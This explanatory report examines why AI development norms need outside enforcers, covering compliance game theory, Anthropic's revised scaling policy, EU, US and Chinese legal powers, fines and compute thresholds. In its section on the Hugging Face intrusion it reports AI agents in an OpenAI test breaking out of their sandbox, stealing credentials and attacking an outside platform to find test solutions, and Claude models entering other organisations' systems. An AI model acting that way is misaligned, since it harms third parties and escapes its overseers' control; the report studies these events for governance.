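# Why AI development norms lack an outside enforcer: regulators' technical capacity and competition between governments

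## Why rival AI developers need an outside enforcer

An AI development norm is a rule of conduct, either voluntary or legally binding, for building or releasing advanced artificial intelligence. A typical norm calls for a developer to test a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, or to stop training when the developer's safeguards are no longer adequate for what the model can do. Such norms matter most for frontier developers, the few companies (including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) that train models at or near the highest current capability.

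Most of these norms started as companies' promises about their own conduct. Anthropic published the first full framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these frameworks in writing their own rules. Public appeals have had less effect. In March 2023 industry leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, but no pause followed, as *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) notes.

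Some developers will keep a norm out of conviction. Others will keep it only if someone detects and penalizes breaches, which could be the developer itself, its rivals, or a third party. Anthropic polices itself through a Responsible Scaling Officer, a channel for staff to report violations anonymously, and a roughly yearly outside review. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), that review covers whether the company followed its main procedures, not the substance of its decisions, and the company's own board approves any change to the rules. Rivals can retaliate by dropping the norm themselves once they see that one developer has broken it, which removes the advantage of breaking it. In third-party enforcement, someone other than the developers bound by the norm, normally a public authority, detects and punishes the breach.

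### Two developers and a fine

Suppose two developers have each promised to spend several months testing every new model before release. Each chooses whether to comply or break the promise without knowing what the other will do. The table gives their payoffs in arbitrary units, with the row developer's first.

| | Rival complies | Rival breaks the norm |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
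| **Developer breaks the norm** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two rival developers are each deciding whether to follow a norm of safety testing before release. If both comply, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one skips the tests, it reaches customers months earlier and gets 5, while its rival gets 0. If both skip them, neither gains a lead and both risk releasing something dangerous, so each gets 1. Each developer therefore does better by skipping the tests whatever its rival does, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival complies and 1 instead of 0 if the rival doesn't. Both end up with 1 when they could have had 3, which is the prisoner's dilemma. Promising to comply doesn't solve the problem, because a promise doesn't change the payoffs.

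A fine can make complying the better choice for both developers. Suppose an authority detects a breach with probability p and then imposes a fine F, in the same units as the payoffs, and each developer cares only about its average return. Breaking the norm then brings an average fine of pF. Against a compliant rival, a developer gets 5 − pF by breaking the norm and 3 by complying, so it complies if pF is more than 2. Against a rival that breaks the norm, it gets 1 − pF by breaking it too and 0 by complying, so it complies if pF is more than 1. If pF is more than 2, therefore, each developer complies whatever its rival does, and both collect 3 and pay no fine. A fine of 10 is enough if the authority catches more than one breach in five (p above 0.2), but an authority that catches only one in twenty (p = 0.05) needs a fine above 40.

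Suppose enforcement is weak, with an expected fine (pF) of 1.5. Breaking the norm against a compliant rival still pays more than complying, 3.5 against 3, but a developer whose rival has already broken it now does better to comply, since 0 beats −0.5. The game can then settle with one developer breaking the norm and coming out ahead despite occasional fines, while the other complies and gets nothing. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, had noted in an earlier report on such commitments that incomplete enforcement could put responsible companies at a disadvantage. Commenters quote that report under his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

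Wrongful fines also weaken deterrence. If the authority fines a compliant developer with probability w, the payoff from complying is 3 − wF, and the condition becomes (p − w)F greater than 2. An authority that catches three breaches in ten but wrongly fines one compliant developer in ten needs a fine above 10, compared with about 6.7 if it fined no compliant developers. A legislature can raise F by amending a statute, at least until the company could not pay. Raising p while keeping w low requires people who can find out what happened inside the company and understand it.

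How far this applies to real developers depends on the payoff of 5 for a lone breach. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, treats AI development as a many-player version of the same dilemma, in which racing leaves each developer better off whatever the others do. The paper is a preliminary working paper, and most of its argument depends on that assumption. If the payoff for a lone breach were only 2, say because customers left after an accident, each developer would prefer to comply as long as it expected the other to comply. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which rivals need reassurance about each other more than they need fines.

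### When rivals can manage without an enforcer

Developers release models repeatedly, which lets them punish each other for breaking a norm. Suppose each developer complies until the other breaks the norm, then breaks it in every later round. The discount factor δ is the weight a developer gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. It reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be no next round.

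Complying for ever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). Breaking the norm brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, which adds up to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Two developers can therefore keep the norm between them without any authority to enforce it, provided each gives the next round at least half the weight of the present one. They may still fail to, because a developer that expects its rival to cheat in every round never has a reason to comply.

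Dasdan, summarising older work in game theory, lists strong conditions for this sort of cooperation: patient players, endless repetition, and actions that everyone can observe. He holds that AI development does not meet them. The observation condition seems the furthest from being met. Rivals can see when a company releases a model, but they cannot easily see how thoroughly it tested the model or what it used the model for internally before release. Suppose the rival notices a breach only with probability q, and cannot infer it from its own losses. Cheating once still gains 2 today, but the punishment, a loss of 2 in every later round, now follows only with probability q, so the threshold for δ rises to 1/(1 + q). The threshold is 0.5, as before, if the rival notices every breach, 0.8 if it notices one in four, and about 0.91 if it notices one in ten.

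A decisive prize for the winner does similar damage. If the first company to reach some level of capability gains a lasting lead, a lone breach may be worth far more than 5. If it is worth 21, the threshold becomes (21 − 3)/(21 − 1) = 0.9. And if winning ends the contest, the loser has no later round in which to retaliate. A payoff of 21 also makes an outside enforcer's job harder, because pF would have to exceed 18 instead of 2, but a public authority can still punish the winner after the loser has dropped out.

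Retaliation has another drawback that the payoffs don't include. A rival punishes a skipped test by skipping its own, so the public gets two untested models instead of one. Dasdan notes that when more companies compete, each benefits less from its own restraint, while the temptation to abandon it stays the same.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic pledged to pause training under certain conditions, but its self-enforcement gave way to the fear of being the only developer to comply. Its 2023 policy set out AI Safety Levels, ranked sets of safeguards the company had to have in place as its models grew more dangerous. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was more direct. If a model in training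 matched one that needed the stronger security standard, and the company did not yet meet that standard, "we will pause training" until it did.

The main text stated the pledge without conditions, but in a footnote two pages later, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In that case, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

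Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026. It now promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained, it will delay until it matches them. In the terms of the game, Anthropic had promised to comply whatever its rivals did and to accept the 0 if they cheated. Now it promises to comply when its rivals comply or when it has a significant lead over them. The observation problem remains, since Anthropic warns that in many cases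 it will not have enough information to know which situation it is in.

The company's central reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused and others carried on without strong safeguards, it wrote in the new policy, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It conceded that this had not yet happened. In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three more specific reasons:

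- Its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies ended only after more powerful models were available.
- The political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and discussion of safety had gained little traction at the US federal level.
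- One company might be unable to meet the higher safety levels alone. The research organisation RAND judged its own top standard for protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) to be "currently not possible".

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that the company felt "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as quoted by Firstpost. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down unless regulators stepped in.

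Critics answered that Anthropic had never committed itself to anything if it could change the terms at will. One commenter under Karnofsky's post recalled employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Another said the change broke a promise on which people had based career decisions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers agree, and that some now give no weight to any lab's safety commitments. Karnofsky argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had described the circumstances in which it might. He accepts that the company let people believe the policy was more binding than that.

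Williams and Freund first reacted negatively but ended up closer to Karnofsky's view. They think the old pledge did some good by making it more damaging to a company's reputation to release a model without adequate safeguards, and they worry that other companies will now weaken their own promises. They also point out that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. Still, they prefer an honest withdrawal to a pledge that the company would have used the footnote to avoid, because relying on the footnote would have given it a motive to play down the risk it was adding. The existing safeguards remained in place.

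Whoever is right about the broken promise, Anthropic's board could rewrite the rule, and nobody outside the company could hold it to the old one. Anthropic itself writes in the new policy that the best way to implement its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate.

Developers sometimes hold back without an enforcer. In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, says the company "would strongly consider pausing" even outside the situations the policy lists. That summer, amid a wave of incidents with rogue AI systems, Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training. Fortune (2026) reports that some in the industry credited the pauses to an open letter in which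 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing frontier development if necessary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it within hours. The pauses are evidence against the bleakest version of the dilemma, but they came after the incidents and on terms the companies set themselves, and many of their employees were asking for something firmer.

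An enforcer needs five things to change the payoffs as the fine does. It needs the legal power to demand information and to impose a penalty that outweighs the gain from a breach. It needs enough technical knowledge to tell a breach from compliance, since missed breaches and wrongful fines both weaken the deterrent. It needs enough staff, money and computing to inspect developers so often that they expect to be caught. It needs independence, both from the companies it inspects and from politicians who would rather see those companies win. Finally, it needs authority across borders, because a rival abroad that escapes the fine could still get the payoff of 5 by breaching.

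## Which authorities can compel an AI developer, and how they have used their powers

An authority can have five legal powers over an AI developer: to demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, order changes, stop a release, and impose a fine. Information and model access help it find a breach, while orders, bans and fines give the developer a reason to avoid one. At the end of 2026, only the European Union holds all five under a law written with the most capable models in mind. China has similar powers over AI services for the general public. The United States relies on state disclosure laws, federal laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, and companies' consent, while the United Kingdom relies only on consent.

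| Authority | Demand information | Obtain model access | Order changes | Stop a release | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (AI Office and European Commission) | Yes | Yes, including all the access the developer's own staff have, and more if needed | Yes | Yes, including withdrawal and recall | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California (SB 53) | Safety frameworks and incident reports | No | No | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
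| New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | Safety frameworks and incident reports | No | No | No | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| US federal government | Only under general laws, such as consumer protection | By agreement, through CAISI | Only under general laws | Through export controls | None specific to AI development norms |
| United Kingdom | By agreement, through UK AISI | By agreement, through UK AISI | No | No | No |
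| China | Yes, for public services | Technical support for inspectors | Yes, for public services | Can suspend a public service | Through cybersecurity and data laws |

### Laws and voluntary arrangements

The EU's powers come from its AI Act. Since 2 August 2025 the Act has required every provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many kinds of task, to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents and assess and reduce "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harms such as help with biological attacks or loss of human control. Nobody could punish a breach until 2 August 2026, when the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, began enforcing the rules (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*,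 2026). Models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's bulletin.

Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code and Meta has not. The Act still applies to Meta. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that companies outside the code can expect more information requests.

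California and New York require less. Their laws make the biggest frontier developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to state officials (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). Under California's SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its published framework breaks the law, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But the developer writes the framework itself and can change it if it publishes the new version with its reasons. SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause, though it would have exposed Anthropic to a penalty for ignoring a pledge that was still in its framework. Illinois will soon also require developers to hire independent auditors.

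China's main rules here are its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. The measures let regulators inspect a provider, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. During an inspection, the provider must explain its training data and algorithms and give technical help. The measures do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in China, so they leave out much of what a frontier developer does before release.

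No US federal statute sets safety rules for frontier models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand documents from companies it suspects of unfair or deceptive practices. In September 2026, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide probe that includes Anthropic and OpenAI, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. Consumer protection law applies more readily to a company that lies about its safety testing than to one that openly stops testing.

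The US government depends on agreements with developers for access to their models. In May 2026, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 evaluations so far, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. This access is deeper than most outsiders get and supports what NIST, CAISI's parent agency, calls "voluntary product improvements", but CAISI cannot order a developer to fix the problems it finds. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tests frontier models without statutory powers over the companies that make them.

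The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also depends on consent. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, and it sets no penalty for a breach. A signatory that broke it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, which may matter a good deal to a company that wants federal contracts.

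### How an EU case proceeds

If the AI Office suspects that a provider released a model without properly assessing its systemic risks, it would normally start with an informal conversation. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where these talks are not enough.

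If the talks fail, the Commission can send a request for information under Article 91 of the Act. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. The provider "shall supply" what the Commission asks for. A provider that ignores the request, or gives incomplete or misleading answers, risks a fine under Article 101. The maximum is 3% of turnover or €15 million, the same as for breaking the safety rules. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million, but the official text has no such tier.

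If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. *Article 92* also lets it investigate systemic risks directly, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. The Commission can ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure it runs on, including access beyond what the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would reveal how inspectors are using the model, so that the provider can't watch the tests and learn what to prepare for.

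These access rules address a problem the AI Office had in the months before August, when it could request access to models but not require it. The Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, The Next Web reported in *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

After testing, the Commission can require changes under Article 93. It can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so it must be able to do the technical work before it can use this power. It can also require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The article's term for these measures is "requesting", but a provider that fails to comply can be fined. If the provider offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding and drop the matter.

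The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and there appears to be an infringement. These measures can include keeping a model off the market.

Before fining a provider, the Commission opens proceedings and sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to answer, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and can ask to see the Commission's file. The Commission can impose a fine only if it finds that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It bases the amount on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

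The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continued, from the date it ended. Each investigative step restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years, and time spent in court does not count. A fine could therefore arrive long after the model that prompted the case has gone out of use, in which case it would deter the developer only if the developer cared about penalties several years away.

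### The first information requests

The Commission first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent requests for information to AI companies. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in their dealings with the AI Office. The Commission's own rules and notices do not give the sending date. A legal briefing on Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, which cannot be right because Borak (2026) had already reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The later date seems to come from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, who publicly confirmed the requests that weekend.

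The legal form of the requests has also caused confusion. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that for some AI *systems*, the products that companies build on models, the AI Office can send either a simple request, which the company may decline to answer, or a formal decision. Article 91 makes no such distinction for general-purpose *models*. A provider must supply the information whatever the request's title, and Article 101 allows a fine if it does not. Article 91 is the natural legal basis for these requests because they went to model providers about their duties as model providers.

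The letters fell into two groups. One group concerned safety and security and went to selected developers of the most advanced models. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarises a report by Euractiv, the Commission asked how these companies protected their models and buildings, and how they would stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked what access they gave outside evaluators, whether they acted on the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitored a model after release.

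The other group concerned copyright and training data. Mondaq says it went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor joined the informal dialogues. In The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), a Commission spokesman says the questionnaires sent to more than 30 companies were mostly about safety and copyright, but does not separate the two groups. It is therefore unclear how many companies had to answer the safety questions.

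The Commission did not name the recipients. *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them, but Euractiv asked all three, as well as Meta and Mistral, and none had responded by publication. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them. The letters may therefore have missed some of the most important companies, at least in August.

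The requests are a preliminary step, and no formal proceedings or fines had become public by early December. That isn't strong evidence that the Commission is reluctant to act. It opened cases within months of gaining similar powers over large online platforms under the Digital Services Act, and Christoph notes that none of those early cases led to a fine in the first year. Still, Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement, four of which have passed, would probably set the tone for years.

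### The Hugging Face intrusion

The safety questions arose from incidents that tested whether any authority had jurisdiction over a model while its developer was evaluating it. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, in a test environment sealed off from the internet except for a tool that installs software packages. It had switched off some safety filters to see the models' full ability. According to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the installation tool, used it to break out, and moved through OpenAI's research systems until they reached a machine with internet access.

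They then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. A malicious dataset caused one of its servers to run the attackers' code. Over a weekend, the agents collected passwords and access keys and spread through several internal systems. According to OpenAI, the models did this because they had inferred that Hugging Face probably held the solutions to their test.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own agents as the source and said it had learned of the problem only from Hugging Face's disclosure. Because OpenAI had missed its own models' attack, a rule that relied on it to report incidents would have had no effect until Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three cases in which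 Claude models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

People with no power to compel OpenAI did most of the investigating. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an independent investigation in August and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI issued its own report the same day. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, according to Axios. According to the Huxiu article, Hugging Face did not publicly seek to hold OpenAI liable and worked with it to repair the damage.

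The Commission was days away from gaining its powers. Its officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed them before going public, The Indian Express reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, told The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Both accounts can be true if the Commission did not tell the Parliament what it knew.

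In October the Commission formally requested detailed information from both companies after judging their voluntary answers insufficient, according to Hardwareluxx's summary of Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The request covered security, external evaluations and the monitoring of model use. At the time of that report, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty.

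It may not have been able to. Hardwareluxx reports that the AI Act generally exempts testing before release, and that experts therefore think it does not cover these incidents. Article 2(8), which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, largely supports the first claim. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model "prior to [its] being placed on the market or put into service". According to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site that reproduces the Act, the exemption is meant to avoid undermining research and development.

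The exemption has limits, though, and some of them bear directly on this case:

- It does not cover testing "in real world conditions". A Commission representative told Euronews that the Act could apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. This is harder to square with the Act's definition, which describes a temporary test of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI had planned a test inside a simulation and lost control of it.
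- It covers only testing that comes before release. The Next Web identifies one of the two models as Sol, OpenAI's flagship, which developers were already comparing with rivals on a public leaderboard that month. If Sol was on the EU market when the test took place, the exemption would not cover OpenAI's work on it. The other model may be a different matter.
- A company may put a model into service without selling it. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act, so companies cannot assume that what stays in-house is out of scope.

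The European Commission says that providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so this duty can arise before release. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but warns that future incidents may fall outside the rules.

The press claim is right about an ordinary test of an unreleased model, but it doesn't settle the Hugging Face case. The gap is still serious, because if a developer tests a wholly new model in isolation and the model escapes, the Commission would have to rely on an untested reading of the real-world exception. In Huxiu, the commentator Zhang Ying traces the problem to drafting that treats a model as a finished product, when the incidents of 2026 happened during training and evaluation.

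### Washington's suspension of Anthropic's models

The US government acted much faster in another case, using a law that has little to do with AI safety. In June 2026 the Commerce Department cited national security and used export controls to make Anthropic cut off access to its latest models. These controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreign countries and foreign nationals. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Ramzanali and Lenhart, who describe both episodes, report that officials lifted the restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations.

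A public authority made Anthropic stop offering a product. No other authority had done this to a frontier developer through the AI-specific laws described above. The episode also weakens the idea that the US government lacks the means to restrain its AI companies, since it quickly found a way once it wanted to.

The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, whom Ramzanali and Lenhart cite, call this kind of action "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, less accountable and less stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules. Under EU rules, a developer can read its duties in advance, answer the Commission's findings and go to court. When a suspension is improvised, the developer has to guess what will satisfy officials, and its rivals cannot tell what conduct would spare them the same treatment. The same president or a successor may not repeat the action.

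Improvisation has some merit when a threat is urgent and Congress has not legislated. But the threat of a suspension deters developers from breaking a norm only if they expect to face one for breaking it and not for following it. The June episode gave them no reason to expect that.

### What the fines would cost

A hypothetical developer has yearly revenue of $40 billion, or about $3.3 billion a month. It faces a 10% chance of punishment for a breach, and any punishment would be the largest possible fine.

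| | Largest fine | Share of one month's revenue | Average cost at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 3% of yearly turnover | $1.2 billion | 36% | $120 million |
| California, one violation | $1 million | 0.03% | $100,000 |

The company earns $1 million in about 13 minutes. The EU fine is 1,200 times as large, but as the earlier game with two developers showed, a fine deters a breach only if the average fine exceeds the gain. Suppose skipping some safety tests lets the developer release a model a month earlier, which raises its revenue for the month by 10%, or $333 million. Ignoring costs, the EU's average fine of $120 million would not deter the developer. For the EU fine to deter it, the chance of punishment would have to be above 28%. The California fine would not deter it even if punishment were certain, unless the state could prove more than 333 separate violations.

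If the early release were worth a month's revenue, an EU fine would be too small to offset the gain, even if the company were certain to be fined. The fine could also be below the 3% ceiling, since the Commission must keep fines proportionate and take account of a company's commitments. The alternative maximum of €15 million makes no difference here, because it exceeds 3% of turnover only for companies with less than €500 million in turnover.

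Orders to stop selling can cost a developer far more than fines. If the same developer earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, withdrawing from that market would cost about $667 million a month, so two months off the market would exceed the largest fine. A developer that took the threat seriously would probably worry more about these orders, under Article 93, than about fines under Article 101. The states have no equivalent power, and their fines are trivial for a company of this size. Their laws may still be useful for exposing breaches to customers, investors and other regulators, who can then react.

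### Federal bills and the new Congress

A federal statute could give the US government permanent powers over frontier developers, and several proposals are circulating. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act days after the Hugging Face disclosure. According to The Next Web, the bipartisan bill would require developers to keep the technical ability to throttle or shut down any model that cost at least $100 million to train. The bill is limited to this emergency measure and does not address most development norms.

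Anthropic privately shared a broader draft bill with lawmakers, and it leaked. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that the draft would override state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. It would allow the government to block a dangerous model, but critics doubt that any model would meet the conditions for blocking. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of the draft. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency with powers over safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection, instead of adding AI to laws built for other industries.

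The November 2026 elections somewhat improved the prospects for legislation. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advocates slowing AI development, counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. A bill needs 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join all the Democrats. Republican senators including Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have already pushed for action on AI, and 80,000 Hours thinks 60 votes are probably attainable.

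Trump, however, opposes binding AI regulation and can veto a bill. Overriding him takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which means at least 11 Republican senators and, on the minimum Democratic count, 40 Republican representatives. 80,000 Hours thinks it would be very hard to get that many votes for a strong bill at the current level of public concern. It thinks narrower measures, such as protecting model weights from theft, have a better chance, but is less certain about whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports to Congress. Lawmakers could also attach money for CAISI to a spending or defence bill that the president would find hard to veto. In the meantime, congressional committees can make company staff answer questions under oath, including about what happened at OpenAI in July, without the president's signature.

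## What a regulator must know to detect a violation

An authority with legal powers over developers also needs the knowledge to use them. Engin, Gordon and colleagues observe in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) that a regulator can require a system to be transparent and still be unable to judge whether it is. An inspector at a frontier developer has to find out whether the law covers a model, what the model can do, how often it fails and what the company did with it before release. The company normally knows far more about these things than the inspector, but several incidents in 2026 surprised the companies themselves.

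### Is the model covered?

The EU and California both decide which models face their strictest rules based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. According to the law firm Freshfields, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, note that California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. The EU also uses 10²³ FLOP as one criterion for whether a model counts as general-purpose, according to the European Commission's summary of its guidelines.

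A common estimate of training compute is

6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these "active" parameters count.

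Suppose a model has 500 billion active parameters and learns from 20 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is six times the EU's threshold but 60% of California's, so the EU would require the developer to assess the model's systemic risk, while SB 53 would require nothing for it. If the model had 2 trillion parameters in total and an inspector mistakenly used that number instead of the active count, the estimate would be 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above California's threshold too.

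The formula gives the same figure as one of the Commission's own examples. The trade site PPC Land reports that the Commission's experts estimated 7.5 × 10²² FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens.

An inspector can also estimate a training run's operations from the hardware, the other method in the European Commission's (2025) guidelines. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on the model family of that name, applies this method by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they reached. For example, 20,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of it, would need about 87 days to perform 6 × 10²⁵ operations. To bring the same run under the EU's threshold, a developer would have to claim that its chips had averaged less than 7% of their peak speed. An engineer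 who had worked on large training runs would find that hard to believe, but an official without that experience might accept it.

Regulators get their compute figures from developers. According to PPC Land, providers estimate their own compute and tell the European Commission which method they used within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to reach it. Outsiders often have to guess. Schwab and colleagues relied on published third-party estimates to judge that Mistral AI and the Canadian company Cohere had not trained a model above California's compute threshold.

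Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that score well, makes the counting harder. The simple formula leaves out the work of producing and grading the attempts. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) describes a common version in which each update takes two forward passes (runs of a model over the text) and one backward pass (the step that works out the adjustments). If both forward passes use models of the same size, that comes to about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, before counting the generation of the answers. The developers of the Thomson models ran 32 extra chips throughout each reinforcement-learning stage to grade answers, and they included those chips in their total. A developer that left out such work could report a total just under the threshold for a model that actually exceeds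 it, so an inspector has to know which stages to ask about.

Reinforcement learning can also improve a model's ability at tasks such as programming while adding little to its total training compute, most of which is used in earlier training. Two models with the same training compute may therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

Distillation further weakens the link between compute and ability. A developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", which gives the student some of the teacher's skill with less compute. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* reports that a student with 4 billion parameters quickly learned the more concise reasoning of a teacher with 8 billion. Its answers became so much shorter that, after the first stage, each training step took less time than in ordinary reinforcement learning. A student with 30 billion active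 parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need only 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the EU's threshold, even if training its teacher had taken 6 × 10²⁵. An inspector who counted only the student's own training would class it with much weaker models. However, the published experiments used very small models and do not establish how much of a frontier model's dangerous ability a student would inherit.

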